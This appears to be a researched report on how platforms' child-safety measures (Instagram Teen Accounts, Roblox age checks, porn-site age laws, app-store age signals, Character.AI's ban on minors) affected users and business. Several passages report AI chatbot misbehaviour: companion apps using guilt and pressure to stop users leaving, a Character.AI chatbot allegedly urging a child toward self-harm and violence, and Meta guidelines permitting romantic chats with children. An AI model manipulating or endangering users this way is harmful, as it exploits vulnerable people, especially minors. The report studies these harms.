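Image matching applies to everyone, but many protections for children depend on knowing who is a child. Age assurance means estimating or verifying a user's age, using anything from a declared birthday to a face scan or an identity document. The weaker methods are easy to cheat, and the stronger ones require more personal information.

In September 2024 Instagram began moving users under 18 into Teen Accounts, which are private by default, accept messages only from people the teenager follows or is connected to, and limit sensitive content. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. This shows how powerful defaults are, but the figure leaves out teenagers who gave a false age. Meta has since used AI to look for them.

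TikTok was ahead of Instagram on one part of this, making the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private by default in January 2021. Instagram did the same for new users under 16 in July. Six months is fast copying, but both companies also knew that Britain's children's code would take effect that September. Instagram also launched Teen Accounts when regulation was pending, a day before a committee of the US House of Representatives considered a children's online safety bill.

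Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, tested Instagram's protections with researchers from New York University and Northeastern University and several child-safety groups. Their September 2025 report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, listed 53 safety features, 47 of which they were able to test.

| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or ineffective | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, with limitations | 9 | 19% |
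| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |

Some of the failures were basic. Reuters repeated part of the work and found that Instagram blocked searches for "skinny thighs", a phrase linked to eating disorders, but allowed "skinnythighs". In a smaller test, young volunteers from two campaign groups set up five Teen Accounts, and Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five.

Meta said the September report misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. The groups behind both tests were campaigning for stricter rules, and counting features gives a minor tool the same weight as private accounts. But outsiders can check the larger test because it describes what happened with each feature, while they cannot see the data behind Meta's reply.

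Instagram evidently remained popular after introducing Teen Accounts, as it announced in September 2025 that it had three billion monthly users. But that worldwide total could easily mask a loss of teenagers, and protections that often fail would hurt the company less than ones that work.

### Roblox puts chat behind an age check

Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users, introduced a stricter age check. Since January 2026, users worldwide have had to complete it before they can use text or voice chat. Most let the app estimate their age from a video of their face, and older users can show an identity document instead. Roblox then limits whom they can talk to based on age. Unlike Character.AI, which barred minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, Roblox was trying to keep children on its service while separating them from adult strangers.

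Roblox had reason to act because several American states had sued it over the grooming of children. In early 2026 it set aside $57 million for settlements with states. The age checks had flaws at first. In January Wired reported that sellers on eBay were offering accounts that had already passed the check, and Roblox acknowledged that some parents had completed it for their children, so the company classed those children as adults. It has since begun to use other clues, such as a player's history and social connections.

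Roblox publishes figures that show what happened to its business. Bookings are what players spend in a quarter, mostly on virtual currency.

| Quarter | Average daily users | Change on a year earlier | Bookings | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 151.5m | +70% | $1.92bn | +70% |
| January–March 2026 | 132m | +35% | $1.7bn | +43% |
| April–June 2026 | 123m | +10% | about $1.55bn | +8% |
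| July–September 2026 | 138m | −9% | $1.7bn | −12% |

The first row comes from Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), which predates the compulsory checks. Revenue still rose by 16% in the latest quarter, but it is a less useful measure here because it reacts slowly. Roblox spreads most sales over the roughly 27 months that a paying user typically stays.

In its *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026), Roblox partly blamed age checks for slower growth. The checks kept unchecked users out of chat and discouraged new users. They also made chat less useful for people who had passed, since fewer other players could talk. By the end of March, 51% of daily users had completed a check.

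Roblox had expected its 2026 bookings to grow by 22–26%, according to BFA Law's *Roblox class action lawsuit*, a page seeking clients for a shareholder case. In April, Roblox cut the forecast to 8–12%, citing the continuing effect of its safety measures. The cut lowered the forecast's midpoint by about $950 million. If Roblox's latest guidance for the final quarter is right, 2026 bookings will be only slightly higher than in 2025.

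That makes Roblox one of the clearest cases of a company reporting a large commercial loss from a safeguard, but the checks cannot explain the whole slowdown. Two games, Grow a Garden and Steal a Brainrot, drew huge numbers of players in 2025, which made the following year look weaker. Russia banned Roblox in December 2025. Roblox also changed which games it recommends, and it attributed the weak second quarter to that change and to lower engagement among younger North Americans, according to MediaPost's *Roblox Hits 123M Q2 Users, Struggles To Engage Young Players*. Roblox has an incentive to blame the safety checks, because that explanation sounds better to regulators than a shortage of popular games.

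Daily users then rose by 15 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%* (Takahashi, 2026). This may not be a recovery, since many children are out of school over the summer, but it happened while the checks were spreading. *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) reports that 64% of daily users had been checked by the end of September, and 75% in the United States and Britain.

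A better estimate might come from Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, where Roblox made the checks compulsory about a month before the rest of the world. Comparing players there with players in similar countries would remove the effect of a worldwide hit game. Even that would not show how many players moved to rivals, because a child who stops playing Roblox may switch to Fortnite or spend the time offline.

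Bookings do not measure whether children are safer. According to Roblox's reply to Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom asked how much the company expected the checks to change its level of risk. Meanwhile, states accused Roblox of doing too little to protect children, and shareholders were suing it over losses that followed its added protections.

### Searches after Pornhub withdrew

American laws requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages provide better evidence of diversion, because they took effect in different states at different times and only some companies obeyed. Louisiana's law came first, in January 2023. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in effect, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

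Pornhub, the largest site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked everyone in almost every other state with an age-check law, which was in effect a very strict safeguard. Its main rival, XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, added no safeguards.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to study how people responded to age-verification laws. For example, they estimated how many people in Louisiana would have searched for Pornhub if the state had passed no law. No single state is a perfect comparison, so they used a synthetic control, a mixture of other states weighted to match Louisiana's earlier search pattern. In one version, the mixture was about 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland, 15% Illinois and 13% Delaware, with small contributions from others. The estimated effect of the law is the gap that opened between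 Louisiana and this mixture after January 2023. For the full group of states, they used a more flexible method based on the same idea.

| Search term | Change over three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| Porn | +4.3% |

A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a person's internet traffic through a computer elsewhere. Someone in Texas can use one to appear to be in Illinois, where Pornhub remained available.

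Pornhub began with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the two largest percentages don't represent equal numbers of searches. A state with 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos would afterwards have 147 and 148. Pornhub loses 153 and XVideos gains 48, so XVideos picks up under a third of the lost searches. That is still enough to move it from a distant second to level with the market leader.

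In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, an earlier version of the study, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) guarded against choosing a convenient method by registering their main hypotheses in advance and then repeating the analysis in 3,200 variations, with different dates, comparison groups and statistical techniques. The direction of the result for Pornhub and XVideos held in at least 98% of the variations, but the VPN result held in only about 81%.

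### Why searches are an imperfect measure of diversion

Searches for a site are an imperfect measure of visits to it. Someone who hears that Pornhub has left Texas may look up the news without visiting the site, and a regular visitor to XVideos may use a bookmark instead of searching. Lang and colleagues found that searches followed estimated visits fairly closely worldwide, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 for the two sites. But a law may change that relationship, because a person who has just lost a favourite site has to search for a new one, and a month later may type its address directly.

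Google's figures also give a term's popularity in one week relative to its most popular week, so they do not show how many people moved. They include no information about age, although the laws exist to protect minors. They can also assign people who evade the law to the wrong state, because Google locates searchers by where their connection appears to be. If a Texan uses a VPN in Illinois, their searches are counted in Illinois instead of Texas, and Illinois may be part of the comparison group.

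Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided several of these problems by using a panel of about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to let a measurement company record their browsing. The company knew where its panel members lived, whatever location their connection suggested. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites before the restrictions, the study found roughly the following:

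- 50 hours were already on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there.
- 30 hours continued on the sites that complied, apparently through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from complying sites to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 hours stopped.

The complying sites therefore lost 20 of their 50 hours, half of them to diversion. That share is higher than the search data suggest, but the amount diverted is smaller than one might expect from a 48% jump in searches for one competitor. Most people who wanted to keep using a complying site found a way to do so.

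The browsing data also leave out private browsing windows, which many people presumably use for pornography. Of the devices studied, 87% were desktop computers, whereas Pornhub gets most of its American visits from phones. The study inferred VPN use from continued visits.

The panel included only adults, and the indirect evidence about minors is contradictory. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely than those aged 25 to 44 to give up the sites, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave similarly. But time on adult sites fell more on desktop computers in households with children than in households without, which might mean that the laws stopped some children from visiting the sites on the family computer.

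These were laws rather than voluntary safeguards, and a complete block is much harsher than an age check. Pornhub took a step closer to a voluntary measure when it removed every video from unverified uploaders, following a New York Times article in December 2020 about abuse videos on the site. Brown and colleagues cite research showing that some of its traffic then moved to competitors. In Britain, where age checks became compulsory for pornography in July 2025, PC Gamer's *Age verification legislation is tanking traffic to sites that comply* likewise described sites that ignored the law as the winners.

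### Moving the check into the app store

If every app checks ages separately, a teenager has to prove her age to each of them, and each has to store or handle the evidence. Alternatively, the phone or app store can find out her age once and share the answer with apps. Apple announced a system like this in February 2025. It lets a parent allow a child's phone to share the child's age range with an app, such as 13 to 15, without revealing a birthday. Google introduced its own age signals for Android later that year.

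Apple acted before Google, but state legislators had already proposed making app stores responsible for checking users' ages. The timing fits Apple trying to influence a law at least as well as it fits Apple setting an example. Google built its version largely to comply with the laws that followed.

| Law | What it requires | Timetable and rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, signed March 2025 | Stores verify users' age groups and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app | As signed, the main duties were due in May 2026 |
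| Texas, signed May 2025 | Similar checks and consent, including for purchases inside apps | Due in January 2026; a federal judge blocked it in December 2025 and Texas appealed |
| California, signed October 2025 | Whoever sets up a device states the user's age, and the system passes one of four age groups to apps | As signed, due in January 2027 |

California's law is much less intrusive because it accepts a declared age and doesn't require identity documents or parental consent for each download. It is also easier to cheat, although a parent setting up a child's first phone has less reason to lie than a 12-year-old who wants to join Instagram.

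Meta, Snap and X publicly praised Utah's law. They argued, probably correctly, that parents would rather deal with one check than dozens. The arrangement also suits them commercially, because Apple and Google would pay for the checks, hold the sensitive documents and face the lawsuits over mistakes. Roblox's experience suggests what a social network could lose by imposing a check alone. If the app store runs the check, every competing app in the store gets the same information, so a teenager who dislikes the check cannot avoid it by switching apps.

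Apple and Google objected that app stores would have to collect personal data even from people who only wanted a weather app, and send users' ages to developers who didn't need them. Google accused Meta of trying to offload its own responsibilities. Bloomberg reported that Meta was helping to fund a group that campaigned for these laws. This looks much like the strategy of raising rivals' costs that Salop and Scheffman described, except that Apple and Google are gatekeepers to Meta as well as rivals. Both Google and Meta supported California's milder version, however.

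Social media companies would still bear some of the burden, because under California's law a company whose app receives an age signal for a 12-year-old can no longer claim that it did not know a child was using the app. Teenagers can also get around a store's age check by using a browser, as they can with its content rules, or by borrowing an adult's phone.

Pornhub's owner also wants age checks to happen on users' devices. Brown and colleagues think this could reduce evasion through VPNs, because the age recorded on a phone stays the same wherever the connection seems to come from. Device checks would not stop people from moving to sites that ignore the age signal.

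### Privacy, free speech and the courts

A website that checks a driving licence may keep a copy, while a shop assistant usually forgets what it said. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed identity photos of about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. Some of those users had sent the photos to appeal against a decision about their age. Adults may also avoid lawful material if they have to identify themselves first, and some have no suitable document.

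Supporters reply that an age check need not reveal a visitor's identity. Louisiana's system, unusually, showed a site only whether the visitor was an adult. Face estimation can work without a name, and a company can delete the image afterwards. These designs reduce the risk, but people still have to trust the company to delete what it promised to. Face estimation is also less accurate near the age limit, so a 19-year-old may still have to produce a document.

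The R Street Institute's *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways* compares age checks to Europe's cookie banners, which burdened everyone and changed little. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, who repeated part of Lang and colleagues' search analysis, argues that the laws may obstruct adults more than minors, who are good at using VPNs. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* criticised Ford's study for making common mistakes with such data. Searches for VPNs do not reveal the searcher's age, so search data cannot show whether minors were the ones evading the checks. A law that does not stop a determined 17-year-old could still be useful if it prevents a nine-year-old from finding pornography by accident.

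In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that states may keep sexual material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenting justices wanted strict scrutiny, which few restrictions on speech survive.

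That ruling does not settle whether the app-store laws will stand, because they cover far more than pornography. Judge Robert Pitman applied strict scrutiny when he blocked Texas's version, and compared the law to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could enter or buy a book. Texas argued that downloading an app often means accepting a contract, which the law does not normally let children do alone. Pitman's order was preliminary, but Apple responded by pausing the changes it had planned for Texas. California's law requires much less of adults, so the same objection is weaker against it.

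## Age limits on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is an AI product for ongoing personal, playful or romantic conversation. Its users may think of it as a friend or partner, so a new restriction can upset them far more than a privacy label or a changed browser setting would. Users of Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, were upset when its maker restricted it in February 2023.

### Replika's erotic role-play

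Replika gives each user a single companion that remembers past conversations, and paying users could have erotic role-play with it. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because nothing prevented children from receiving sexual replies. Luka then removed erotic role-play for adults as well as children. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of sudden changes to companion apps, reports that Luka gave no warning.

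Many users reacted as if someone had died or changed beyond recognition. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors studied these reactions. According to Do and colleagues' summary of the research, some users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual, mourned it and reported worse mental health, although the app still worked.

In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February 2023, but not for newer users. This limited the loss of existing customers, who had paid for the feature and were most attached to their companions. The cutoff protected children poorly, because a 15-year-old who had signed up in January with a false age counted as an existing user.

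Replika therefore partially withdrew a safeguard. Its case doesn't show that rivals gained, since complaints on Reddit don't show how many people cancelled or where they went.

### How Character.AI came to ban minors

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created, many from films, games and cartoons. Two former Google engineers founded the company, which opened the service to the public in 2022 and accepted users aged 13 and over. It had about 3.5 million daily visitors in 2024 and more than six million daily users by late 2025.

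The number of teenagers among them is uncertain. *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* (Jones) cites Similarweb estimates that 52% of the site's American visitors were aged 18 to 24, compared with 26% of ChatGPT's, but Similarweb doesn't publish figures for under-18s. State attorneys general later said that minors held 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). If that count relies on the ages users gave, it misses children who lied about their age.

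Some of these teenagers were very attached to the characters. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to be by or about teenagers. The posts described companion chatbots as a source of comfort and a place to explore identity, but also described dependence and trouble at school. The researchers searched for signs of overreliance, so the posts can't show how common it is.

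In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after a long romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. Two Texas families then sued on behalf of children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had told one of the children to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

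The company first responded with a version for teenagers that restricted romantic and other mature conversations. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It initially limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit as the deadline approached. Some of the heaviest teenage users got a few extra weeks of hour-long chats.

Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported that the company wanted to set a precedent and said it was going further than its peers. The company also cited questions from regulators. The FTC was already investigating how seven companies' chatbots affected children, and the day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

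Character.AI was the first large companion service with a teenage following to bar minors from open-ended chat, but it had admitted 13-year-olds for three years and acted a year after the first lawsuit over a death. Its experience since then is weak evidence about companies that add a safeguard before anyone is hurt, because they would lose users without facing the same lawsuits.

The ban covered only open-ended chat, so under-18s could still use Stories, a feature for interactive fiction, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint (2026). Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described as the first case of its kind from a state. The company settled several families' lawsuits the same month. A safeguard does not cancel liability for earlier harm, and it may not deter new plaintiffs.

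### Where the excluded teenagers went

The best evidence of diversion comes from developers who recruited Character.AI's former users. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) draws on interviews with four people who had built small companion sites, often alone. After the ban, teenagers on Reddit asked for alternatives, and developers replied with advertisements for their own products. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said of people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old.

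| Site | What its developer told the Bureau |
|---|---|
| Seewa AI | Launched in March 2026; nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in subscriptions |
| HereHaven | Launched in January 2026; core users aged about 16 to 25 |
| OpenCharacter | 100,000 users, the first 10,000 mainly from Reddit comments and paid TikTok influencers |
| AICHIKI | Raised its declared minimum age from 13 to 16 |

The interviews are good evidence that developers tried to attract these users and that some came, but poor evidence of how many, because the developers supplied their own figures and a founder hoping to sell a site has reason to make it sound popular. OpenCharacter's users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately", but the site collected no ages, and the Bureau does not say when the site launched. Some of its users may have been adults who disliked Character.AI's content filters.

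Even if all 100,000 were teenagers who had left because of the ban, they would equal less than 5% of the 2.1 million American accounts held by minors. The other minors may have moved to a larger service, lied about their age, switched to Stories or stopped.

Larger rivals, such as PolyBuzz, Chai, Talkie and JanitorAI, could have absorbed far more people than a site with 400 users. If their total visits were higher after November 2025 than before, that would not show that teenagers caused the rise. Similarweb's age data start at 18, and many people use these services through apps rather than websites. A researcher would also have to separate the ban's effects from those of disruptions at several of the rivals. Talkie lost its iPhone app, Chai experimented with hiding chats more than 14 days old, and JanitorAI lost access to a model it relied on.

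Total demand is large. The Bureau cites an analysis of 110 companion sites that estimated between 46 million and 91 million visits a month from British users. This estimate doesn't measure how visits changed, so it can't show what the ban did, and the wide range suggests such estimates are rough.

Do and colleagues describe a survey of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down with about a week's notice. Many tried to recreate their companion on another platform, which gives some idea of how users behave when an app closes. But the respondents were adults who chose to answer a survey about losing a companion, and none of them had the option of staying on Soulmate.

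### Whether the alternatives are less safe

The small sites often checked age with only a tickbox. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted, but its developer could read all of them, and about a third of the photos users uploaded were tagged "intimate". OpenCharacter let people connect models whose safety training had been removed. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs AICHIKI with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away.

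Companion apps can differ widely in how they respond when a user says goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two co-authors collected 200 of these replies from each of six popular apps and counted those that tried to keep the user talking, for instance by inducing guilt, hinting at something the user would miss or implying that the user could not leave.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
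|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The five apps that used these tactics averaged 37.4%. In follow-up experiments, the tactics increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times.

By this measure, a teenager who moved from Character.AI to PolyBuzz would have met more than twice as much manipulation, and one who moved to Chai half as much. The test predates the ban and covers only one behaviour, so an app that lets people leave without manipulation could still respond dangerously to a user in crisis. But the result for Flourish, a wellbeing app, suggests that chatbots can be built without manipulative goodbyes.

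### Distress after a companion changes

The ban could also harm the people it was meant to protect. Do and colleagues compiled 30 events since 2023 in which a company altered or removed companions, and found that safety or legal compliance was a reason for half of them. For 19 events, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used computer classifiers to estimate how many posts expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They used discussions of films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls, to avoid mistaking a general rise in distress online for an effect of the change.

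After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, though the uncertainty range for the second estimate includes no increase. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before the change, about 5.5% would do so after it. The effects were larger when a change removed something that sustained the relationship, as Replika's did. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations.

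These results do not show that the Character.AI ban made teenagers' mental health worse. The researchers mostly selected changes that had already provoked complaints, and Reddit users are probably more attached to their companions than other people. The classifiers measured language rather than illness, and a two-week window is too short to show harm that a ban might prevent over several years. The results support phasing in a ban and helping users through it more than they support letting minors keep using the chatbots. They don't show how many users migrated.

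### Whether the ban sank the company

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it imposed the ban. A sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, allows a rough test of whether the ban caused the bankruptcy.

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports most of the revenue figures from the declaration. The computing costs come from reporting by the news site 404 Media, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

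| Monthly amount | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $0.6m (January 2024) | $2.8m (August) |
| Advertising revenue | $0.5m (July 2025) | $2.5m (August) |
| Computing costs | $13.8m (2024), $10m (2025) | About $7m (January–August average) |
| Operating loss | | $8–9m (August) |

Revenue was at its highest nine months after the ban, but computing alone still cost more than the company earned. The company described a loss of $8–9 million a month as an improvement. It had cut costs by renting cheaper chips, reducing staff and adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own.

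The loss of teenage users could explain little of the company's loss. If under-18s had made up a tenth of users, as they did of American accounts, and each had brought in as much money as an adult, August revenue would have been $5.9 million instead of $5.3 million. The company would still have lost well over $7 million. Even if teenagers had doubled its revenue, it would have lost around $3 million, before paying for the computing they used. Many probably used the free version, so excluding them may have saved money.

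The company's troubles also began before the ban. Google hired its founders in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, and a year later executives were discussing a sale, according to Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*. The company told the court that legal costs contributed to its failure but that the business was unsustainable even without them, Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

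The ban may still have done damage that does not show up in the revenue figures. Adams reported about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the service. Rijo notes that it is unclear from the declaration whether these figures come from before or after the ban. In 2025 the company had claimed about 20 million monthly users. If both user counts are right and Adams's dates from after the ban, the company lost about eight million users, far more than the number of minors it knew about. Many of them might have been teenagers posing as adults who were caught by the new age checks. Others might have been adults who disliked the checks, the new adverts, the cheaper models or the removal of Disney's characters after a legal threat.

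The declaration also does not separate the financial effects of the ban from those of the lawsuits that prompted it. Lawsuits and regulators discouraged investors, and a company losing this much money cannot last long without new investment. The ban might have reassured some investors by reducing future claims, or alarmed them by removing the users most likely to make the service grow. Adams works for the firm that the company proposed as its financial adviser, and he wrote the declaration to support a quick sale. His sworn revenue figures are fairly reliable, but his explanation of the failure deserves more caution.

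On balance, the ban was at most a minor cause of the bankruptcy. Character.AI was losing money on a product that was expensive to run. A competitor with the same finances but no age limit would probably have failed too, unless it could keep raising money.

The company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the service if nobody offered to keep it running. In early December, a firm called Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The New York investment firm Octave Advisors backs Smirks and Pangs. Disney agreed to pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

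Forty-two attorneys general had tried to block a sale, largely because of children's intimate conversations with the chatbots. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The sales still need approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

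### What OpenAI and Meta did

Larger companies added protections for minors around the same time, but only one of them did anything close to copying the ban.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Lets parents link to a teenager's ChatGPT account, set quiet hours and switch off some features |
| October 2025 | Meta | Announces controls that will let parents block AI characters |
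| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Starts estimating which ChatGPT users are minors and restricting what they see |
| January 2026 | Meta | Announces a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters |

OpenAI's parental controls came a month before Character.AI announced its ban, so they cannot have been a response to it. They followed an August 2025 lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The controls require a parent to set them up and a teenager to agree to link accounts, and Wood found evidence that few people use such tools.

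By default, ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day when the user is active. Users who seem to be under 18 get a version with less graphic violence and no sexual or romantic role-play. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age. Teenagers can still have open-ended conversations, so the restriction is much weaker than Character.AI's.

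OpenAI also hoped to use age checks to offer adults more. In October 2025 Sam Altman said verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December. The company postponed the launch and reportedly put the plan on hold in March 2026. Like the age ratings that Nintendo accepted, an age check can protect minors and remove a reason for restricting everyone else, so a company may become less cautious overall even as it protects children better.

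Meta came closest to following Character.AI. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were wrong and removed them. It first planned to let parents block some or all AI characters and see summaries of what their teenagers discussed. Less than three months after Character.AI announced its ban, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant.

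Meta may have followed Character.AI's example, since a rival's ban made it harder to argue that minors needed these characters. But the FTC was also investigating Meta, and the company was about to face a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms. The change was also less disruptive for Meta, because AI characters were a small addition to Instagram and Facebook, whereas open-ended chat was Character.AI's main product.

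One large rival temporarily adopted a measure close to a ban, which is not enough to establish an industry norm. The protections spread in a weaker form, as parental controls and filters, which drive away fewer users than a ban.

### The companion chatbot laws

California's governor signed the state's companion chatbot law on 13 October 2025, two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because it defines these systems by what they can do rather than how they are advertised, it may cover general assistants as well as companion apps.

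Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. They must publish the details of this procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how often they make these referrals.

A company that knows a user is a minor has further duties. It must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

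The law does not ban minors or require companies to check ages, so it requires much less than Character.AI did. A company that never asks users' ages may also find it easier to say it didn't know a user was a child. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have let children use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it would amount to a complete ban.

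Other states have followed. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws in 2026 by the end of July, and ten of the new laws contained specific provisions for minors. JCOTS argues that lawmakers should not treat companion apps as a separate category, because people also turn to general chatbots for emotional support and can suffer the same harms. Another reason to cover both is that teenagers could get around limits on companion apps by asking a general assistant to play the same character.

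China's rules go further for children. Five state agencies issued them in April 2026, effective 15 July (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, *When AI Companions Disappear*, 2026). The rules forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age. Companies must also step in when they detect a risk to a user, let people copy their data, give notice before closing a service and provide a way to appeal.

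In response to the same text, several large providers restricted or retired user-created companions, while others kept operating with adjustments. Yuan and colleagues caution that the measures may not have caused any particular withdrawal, since a company might have used the new rules as an excuse to close an unprofitable feature. Users noticed the differences and argued over whether to blame the regulator or their provider.

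The researchers studied 89 posts on the social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users moved their companions to other services, although those services had to follow the same rules and might withdraw the companions next. Others tried to rebuild a companion on their own computer, which takes equipment and skill that many people lack. A national law can remove much of the benefit of switching between domestic companies, but rules for providers can't easily stop people from running open-weight models themselves. The posts came from people who discussed their loss in public, so they show which options users tried but not how many users chose each one.

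Small foreign sites are another gap in enforcement. The Bureau reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, is investigating one of the larger companion services over its age checks, but campaigners fear it will overlook small, risky platforms. Seewa AI's developer built his site in three weeks. If a regulator closes a site like that, someone can replace it within a month, and its users already know where on Reddit to ask for an alternative.

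## Restricted and unrestricted launches of generative AI

The small companion sites that recruited Character.AI's users could build on models that other companies had already released. A decision to restrict or release a model therefore affects many products besides its maker's own. Several generative AI products for making pictures, text or speech launched around the same time as a less restricted competitor. Their success can be compared, but only roughly, because the products also differed in price, quality and reach.

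### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022, OpenAI gave about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users a preview of DALL·E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. Everyone else had to join a waiting list for access. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company set the system to reject uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, to make deceptive pictures harder to produce.

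Misuse seemed rare at first. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, or at most about 15 violations per 100,000 images. But these were selected users who knew they could lose their access, so the rate was a poor guide to how the public would behave.

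Stability AI, a London startup, took the opposite approach in August 2022 by publishing the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which could run on a single good graphics card. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and a safety filter that was on by default but easy to adjust. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that Stable Diffusion lacked DALL·E 2's block on public figures.

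OpenAI loosened its own limits in stages.

| Date | Change | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Up to 1,000 new users a week | Lessons from early users and better filters |
| July 2022 | Invitations to one million people on the waiting list | Greater confidence in its safety systems |
| September 2022 | Users may edit photos of real faces | Better safety systems and requests from users |
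| September 2022 | No more waiting list | Stronger filters and new ways to detect misuse |
| March 2025 | ChatGPT may depict adult public figures unless they opt out | More precise controls, and the value of satire and education |

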